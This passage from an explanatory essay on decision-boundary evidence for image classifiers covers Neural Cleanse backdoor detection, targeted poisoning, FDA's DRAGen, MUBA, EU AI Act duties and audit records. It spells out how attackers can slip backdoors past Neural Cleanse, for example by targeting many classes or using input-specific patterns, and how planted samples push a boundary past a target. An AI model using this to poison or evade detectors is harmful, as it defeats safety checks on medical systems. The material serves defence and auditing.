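The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 0 keeps the original and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss for class t on these altered images plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The result is approximately the smallest patch that makes the network classify all the images as class t. This patch usually has to cover much of the object in a clean network, but is far smaller in a network with a backdoor.

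Neural Cleanse uses medians to decide which masks are unusually small. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 62, 75, 58, 81, 70, 66, 9, 73, 68 and 77 pixels.

1. The median size is 69.
2. The distances from 69 are 7, 6, 11, 12, 1, 3, 60, 4, 1 and 8, and their median is 6.5.
3. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives 9.6. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
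4. The class with the 9-pixel mask gets a score of 60/9.6, or 6.2. The next smallest mask, at 58 pixels, gets 1.1.

The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2, so it flags only the class with the 9-pixel mask. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. Here it would be 20.5, which puts the 9-pixel mask only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. With ten values, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

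The median-based outlier test fails if the attacker targets many classes. Suppose four of the ten masks have sizes of 8, 9, 10 and 12, and the others 58, 62, 66, 70, 75 and 81. The median is 60, the median distance from it is 18, and the smallest mask scores only 1.95, so all four backdoors go undetected. With only two classes, the score is always 0.67, because both values are equally far from their median. The test therefore cannot work on a classifier that only separates normal from abnormal scans.

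Other failures come from the assumption that a backdoor is a small, fixed patch that works on every image. An attacker can spread a faint pattern over the whole image, bend the image slightly or use a different pattern for each input. The backdoor can also respond only to images from one class, so no small patch moves images from all the other classes into the target class. An attacker who controls training can try to make the masks for all classes similar in size.

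The search can also raise a false alarm on a clean network, because a small universal change may be enough to move inputs into a dominant class or a class that people recognise by a small detail. To check for this, a defender can train the same design on trusted data and repeat the search. If the same class again needs only a small patch, the cause is probably the task or the architecture, not an attacker.

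NIST's 2025 guidance lists reconstructing the pattern as one of several defences. Defenders also look for suspicious examples in the training data and inspect trained networks for signs of tampering. If they find a backdoor, they can remove the units that respond to it or retrain the network. NIST warns that methods that assume a fixed pattern have difficulty with newer backdoors, such as those that use a natural object or a pattern that changes with the input. Defenders therefore need to test a repaired network against several types of pattern and measure its clean accuracy.

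### Planted samples that move the boundary

Poisoning can also target one particular input without using any pattern. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that simulates such attacks on a developer's own training data and displays the results.

One of its attacks creates a sample halfway between the target and the nearest example of the class the attacker wants. Suppose the target is at 10 on a line, the nearest such example is at 0 and the boundary is at 6. The halfway point, 5, is on the desired class's side of the boundary, so the attacker adds it to the training data with that class's label. After retraining, the boundary might be at 8. The next halfway point, between 5 and 10, is 7.5, which is also on the desired side, so the attacker adds it too. Repeating this pushes the boundary towards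 the target and eventually past it.

Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 handwritten sixes and eights, then calculated how many training samples an attacker would have to add to change each image's predicted class. Their second attack, which alters copies of real examples, needed 14 added samples for the most resistant image. Overall accuracy barely changed. On the map of the data, the added samples formed a trail from the sixes into the eights, and the targeted image ended up just across the new boundary.

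The damage was wider in a spam filter trained on 400 emails. Adding 51 samples to change the class of one email raised the number of missed spam messages from 16 to 30. Most of the other emails that changed class had been close to the old boundary. Changing the class of a different email took only 29 samples and did nearly as much damage.

These displays help a developer see which training examples an attacker could exploit. They do not show whether an analyst could find real poisoning, because the tool marks the samples it has added. In the spam data, the two classes and the added samples overlapped heavily on the map, so an analyst without those marks would have had little basis for identifying the added samples.

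The tool also greatly overstates distances to the boundary in high dimensions, because it estimates them by moving in random directions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the shortest distance found in 100 random directions would typically be about 11 times the true distance. Both case studies used logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, so the distance formula would have given the exact answer. Simulating attacks on all 400 examples took about 15 minutes, and larger data sets would require sampling.

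### A weakness found, none found, or none present

A single working attack proves that a classifier has a weakness. A picture of the decision boundary can help show this if it leads to an input that anyone can test, such as an image that the classifier mislabels once a recovered patch is added. The patch should also work on images that were not used to find it. Even then, the test doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, only that the patch works.

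If a search finds nothing, the result depends on how thorough the search was. An analyst can fairly report that "Neural Cleanse flagged no class" if they also state which images and settings they used. They can include a picture to show where they searched.

Showing that a classifier has no weakness requires a proof, which holds only within its stated limits. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of length 0.5 or less alters an image's class. An attacker's patch that turns nine black pixels white has a length of √27, or about 5.2, far outside the proven range. No picture can show that weaknesses are absent even within that range, because it shows only a sample of the possible inputs or a surface through them.

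## Boundary evidence and accountability in safety-critical uses

When a medical classifier misses a disease, a regulator or a court may need to know whether its developer could have foreseen the mistake. Accountability means that an outside party can establish what the developer knew, tested and changed. Accuracy figures and incident logs provide only part of this evidence, because accuracy is an average over one test set and a log contains only failures that someone noticed. Boundary measurements can show a developer before release that a particular kind of mistake is likely in patients missing from the test set. If the developer keeps the dated results, they are also evidence of what it knew.

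### Sampling between patients with DRAGen

Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, developed a method of this kind called DRAGen. In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested it on classifiers that inferred a patient's sex, race, age group or COVID status from a chest X-ray. Most of these tasks have no medical use, but their correct answers were on record.

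To imitate a developer with limited data, the researchers trained the classifiers only on black and white patients in their 40s or 60s. With two sexes and two COVID results, this gave 16 subgroups. They kept patients of other races and ages aside as the new population. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose three X-rays at random from one subgroup, such as white women in their 60s without COVID. The three images define a plane.
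2. Generate blends spread evenly between the three images and classify each one. A blend has no true diagnosis, so the class that the three patients share serves as the reference.
3. Calculate the share of blends that receive that class.
4. Repeat this for 50 sets of three images in each subgroup, 800 in all, and average the shares.

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the blends between COVID-negative patients as negative, but only 55% of those between COVID-positive patients as positive. It labels the other 45% as negative, so the negative class covers (80 + 45)/2, or 62.5%, of the sampled area. Burgon and colleagues call such a class the "preferred" class.

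A badly chosen cut-off score could produce the same imbalance, so the researchers set each cut-off to make the two kinds of error about equally common on a separate set of familiar patients. Each classifier averaged the outputs of 20 ResNet-18 networks, which reduced the effect of random starting weights. Across 25 splits of the data, the preferred classes were consistently female, white, COVID-negative and 60s.

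### How well it predicted errors in new patients

If the method works, the classifier's errors on new patients should lean towards the preferred class. The table compares familiar patients with new patients whom the classifier could still classify correctly, such as a 75-year-old woman in the sex task.

| Task | Preferred class | Familiar patients, preferred class correct | Familiar patients, other class correct | New patients, preferred class correct | New patients, other class correct |
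|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID status | Negative | 64.1% | 63.8% | 75.7% | 57.2% |
| Sex | Female | 89.9% | 86.6% | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| Age group | 60s | 79.9% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 75.6% |
| Race | White | 79.2% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% |

The COVID result is the strongest support for boundary evidence. The average accuracy for the two classes rose from 64% to 66%, so an overall figure would not have revealed the problem. But the classifier missed 43% of the new patients with COVID, compared with 36% of the familiar ones. The gap between the sexes also widened, as predicted.

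The prediction was less accurate on the other two tasks, where the age gap narrowed and the small racial gap was in the opposite direction. Burgon and colleagues suggest that a classifier can handle patients with one new attribute but starts to favor one class when two attributes are new. Four tasks are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

They also say that ordinary accuracy could not have revealed the preferred classes. That is convincing for COVID, where the accuracies for familiar patients differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but less so for sex and age, where the preferred class already had the higher accuracy.

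Another test used patients who belonged to neither of the classes a classifier could choose. The race classifier labelled 71% of patients of other races as white, its preferred class. About 87% of those patients were Asian, according to the paper's patient counts, so the result may partly reflect how similar their X-rays were to those of white patients. The age classifier labelled 12.9% of patients under 40 as being in their 60s, but only 5.5% of patients over 70 as being in their 40s. This fits its preference for the 60s, although the effect is small.

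The 25 repetitions are much weaker evidence than 25 independent studies, because they all used the same image collection, architecture and training method. Also, three overlaid X-rays are blurrier than one, so the preferred class may simply be the one that the network gives to blurry images. Classifying single X-rays blurred by a similar amount would test this.

It is also unclear how many patients the analysis needs. The results barely changed when the researchers used more than 50 sets of three images per subgroup, but more sets do not add patients. The smallest subgroup had 87 patients, and the researchers reserved a fifth of the images, about 17, for this analysis, so each image appeared about nine times across 50 sets.

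The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included DRAGen since September 2025. The entry describes it as a way to learn whether false positives or false negatives are more likely in patients missing from the data. It recommends the tool particularly when test data are limited, but states that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate is unknown. The tool works only with two-class image classifiers. Burgon and colleagues add that it cannot determine which of two classifiers will perform better on new patients.

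The FDA warns companies in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated the suitability of these tools for any specific use, so a catalog entry is not regulatory approval.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. Under the robustness rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Article 15 sets no numerical limits and does not mention boundary analysis.

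Developers must also prepare technical documentation, whose contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. It includes:

- the metrics used for accuracy and robustness, and why they suit the system;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
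- relevant changes during the system's life.

Annex IV does not mention boundary analysis either, but a developer could include it under several of its headings. The Commission could also add boundary analysis to the annex, because Article 11 allows changes to Annex IV as technology develops.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, partly because technical standards were late (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For most systems on the market by then, the duties will apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without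 such a change.

The duties for medical devices may still change, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full.

Aircraft and road vehicles are regulated by their own safety laws rather than directly by Article 15 of the AI Act. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendments on aviation do not mention boundary analysis.

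In January 2025, the US FDA issued non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that labels report performance by patient group, hospital site and equipment, with confidence intervals, and describe all known limitations. Its example performance metrics for labels include sensitivity and specificity, but no boundary measurement. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists a final version of the guidance among the agency's priorities for the following 12 months.

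A company could still submit a DRAGen result, and the draft encourages companies to discuss novel validation methods with the agency early. The result could also support a stated limitation, such as "may miss more COVID cases in patients younger than 40 or older than 69".

### Boundary tests in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. *MEDISURE*, work from NHS England by Byfield, Poulett and colleagues, shows where boundary evidence could fit. It adapts boundary testing, a standard software practice that concentrates tests where a program's behaviour should change.

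Mix-Up Boundary Analysis (MUBA) blends every test image of one class with every test image of another in varying proportions. It records the proportion at which the predicted class changes and plots these proportions as a histogram. A second histogram shows where the wrong predictions occur. DRAGen instead blends images of patients from the same class to test whether the prediction stays the same.

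The researchers tested MUBA on a classifier that looks for tumours in brain scans. They paired each of the 17 test scans without a tumour with each of the 21 that had one, which made 357 pairs. With 60 blends per pair, the classifier labelled 21,420 images. They compared a version that was 97% accurate with one that was 71% accurate. The more accurate version changed its prediction near the halfway point (0.5) between the two scans, and the less accurate one at about 0.3.

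Byfield and colleagues seem to have misread the second result. The left side of their charts represents blends that are mostly a "no tumour" scan. They correctly interpret the better version's boundary, slightly left of the middle, as a lean towards "tumour". The weaker version's boundary is farther left, yet they describe it as a lean towards "no tumour". If both charts use the same scale, the weaker version classifies a blend with only about 30% of a tumour scan as "tumour". It would then be prone to false alarms, and a safety argument that repeated the paper's reading would prepare doctors for missed tumours instead.

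They also treat a boundary at the halfway point as the most robust, but blending can miss the nearest boundary. A screening developer may want the boundary closer to "no tumour", because missing a tumour usually does more harm than raising a false alarm.

Byfield and colleagues present MUBA as an addition to ordinary quality tests and set no pass mark. MUBA could support one part of a hospital's argument. If the main claim is that the classifier rarely misses tumours in the hospital's own patients, the direct evidence is the miss rate on local scans. With only 21 tumour scans, the true miss rate could be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence, even if the classifier missed none, so the hospital would need more scans.

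MUBA could then support a narrower claim about an update. If the average change point on the same pairs rose from 0.45 to 0.60, blends would, on average, have to contain more of the tumour scan before the new version predicted a tumour. This would be a reason to test for missed tumours before installing the update, but it would not by itself prove that the update was worse, because blended scans are not scans of real patients.

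### An auditable record

An outside party can check such a comparison only if the developer has kept the necessary material. The table outlines a record that would allow this check.

| Item | What to keep | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights of every release and of selected moments in training | Whether the tested classifier is the one in use |
| Reference inputs | A fixed set of inputs with their labels and patient groups | Whether predictions changed for the same patients |
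| Random seeds | The starting numbers for training, sampling and drawing | Whether the results can be repeated |
| Drawing method | Software version, settings and measured error | How much of a picture comes from the tool |
| Boundary distances | An upper bound from an attack and a lower bound from a proof, with the way of measuring length | Whether the boundary has moved closer to an input |
| Changes | New data, corrected labels and altered settings, with results before and after | What the developer changed and what effect it had |

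Storing a classifier's weights takes little space. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up roughly 45 megabytes, so the 20 networks in one DRAGen classifier need about 0.9 gigabytes. Keeping the weights is more important than keeping the training seed, because the same seed can produce slightly different weights on different hardware.

A developer could replace a file or change its date after an accident. To show that it hasn't done so, it can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and deposit the code with an outside body on the day of the test. The log should also list every test the developer ran, because the developer could otherwise sign a report of one good result and leave out nine bad ones.

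The drawing error should be a number relevant to the claim, such as a decision boundary map's accuracy on held-out images. A replay of training should come with new drawings of the same checkpoints.

Bounds on the boundary distance prevent a weak attack from being mistaken for an improvement in the classifier. Suppose that in release 1 the boundary distance of a reference image is between 0.05 and 0.40. If an attack on release 2 succeeds with a change of 0.30, the boundary may or may not have moved. If it succeeds with a change of 0.04, the boundary has moved closer. If a verifier proves that no change below 0.45 alters the class, the boundary has moved away.

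Most of this record would fit under the headings of Annex IV, but neither Annex IV nor Article 15 requires all of it. In the EU, a record of changes could also help to decide whether an older system has changed enough for the high-risk duties to apply.

In the US, the record could support a predetermined change control plan, under which a company gets permission in advance for specified future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans. A boundary comparison on fixed reference inputs could be one of the tests each change has to pass.

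### Objections and replies

**Developers can show only the slices that look good.** With thousands of possible slices, some will look good for almost any classifier. To prevent this selection, the developer first deposits a hash of the finished classifier, and the auditor then draws a random seed that selects the slices. If a defect appears in 10% of slices, the chance that 50 random slices all miss it is 0.5%. The developer could still influence the result by choosing easy reference inputs, so the auditor should add some that the developer has never seen.

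Another objection is that the result depends on the method. For example, the ordinary and Shapley maps of one house-number classifier looked very different. DRAGen and MUBA avoid projection, but each still depends on how it blends images. An auditor can respond by treating a pattern as a lead and testing it on real inputs. If DRAGen suggests that a classifier favours "COVID-negative", the next step is to collect X-rays from the missing patient groups and count the missed cases. This response is weakest when those X-rays are hard to collect, which is also when a developer has more need for DRAGen.

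No agreed thresholds exist for boundary measurements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission must encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A regulator could not reasonably reject a device because its preferred class covers 62.5% of the sampled area, since nobody has shown how much harm to expect at that level. Setting a threshold would require measuring many classifiers before release and then counting their errors in new populations. Until that is done, comparing releases of one classifier is easier to defend than applying a fixed threshold.

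Outsiders can run only the analyses that their level of access to the classifier allows. MUBA needs only predicted labels, so a hospital could run it on a product without the developer's help. DRAGen needs the classifier as a file in a standard format. Many attacks need gradients, and studying the training history requires checkpoints.

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, market surveillance authorities have full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system, where relevant and necessary for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention trained weights or checkpoints, and it does not give hospitals or injured patients access. A developer could let an independent laboratory test the classifier and publish the results without releasing the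 classifier itself.

The most serious objection is that boundary evidence can give false reassurance. A histogram of 21,420 blends made from only 38 scans can look like a much larger test than it is. An accuracy of 97% on 38 scans means one mistake, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 86% to 99.9%. A report should therefore state the number of patients beside the number of synthetic images, and say what the method could have missed. Even then, a busy reader may remember the picture and forget the warning, so a regulator should not accept boundary evidence in place of tests on real patients.

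### Formal verification as rival evidence

Formal verification avoids several of these objections. An auditor can check a verifier's counterexample by running the classifier on it, and a valid proof does not depend on which slice the developer chose. If a verifier finishes, its result is also easier to turn into a requirement than the shape of a region on a map.

Suppose an auditor uses a verifier to test whether 1,000 scans keep their class when each pixel's brightness changes by up to one step. The verifier proves that 620 do, finds counterexamples for 250 and runs out of time on the other 130. Between 62% and 75% of the scans therefore withstand such changes. Random slices cannot provide a lower limit like the 62%, however many the auditor draws.

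But a proof covers only the set of inputs in its specification, and "an X-ray of a patient over 70" is harder to express mathematically than "up to one brightness step per pixel". DRAGen detected the lean towards "COVID-negative" in new patients, which no such proof would cover, but it did so without a guarantee. A prediction can also be proved stable and still be wrong. If the classifier labels a tumour scan "no tumour", a verifier may prove that small changes to the scan will not change that label.

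Classifier size also limits verification. A DRAGen classifier with 20 ResNet-18 networks has about 220 million weights, more than any image classifier in the 2026 verification competition. Weight count alone does not determine whether a proof is possible, but a developer should expect the verifier to leave more cases unfinished.

The evidence a regulator should ask for depends on the claim. If a manufacturer claims that sensor noise below a stated limit cannot change a decision, the regulator should ask for a proof and treat pictures of the boundary as illustrations. When a classifier will be used in a new hospital or age group, boundary analysis can suggest which patients to test first, but the evidence for approval has to come from testing those patients.
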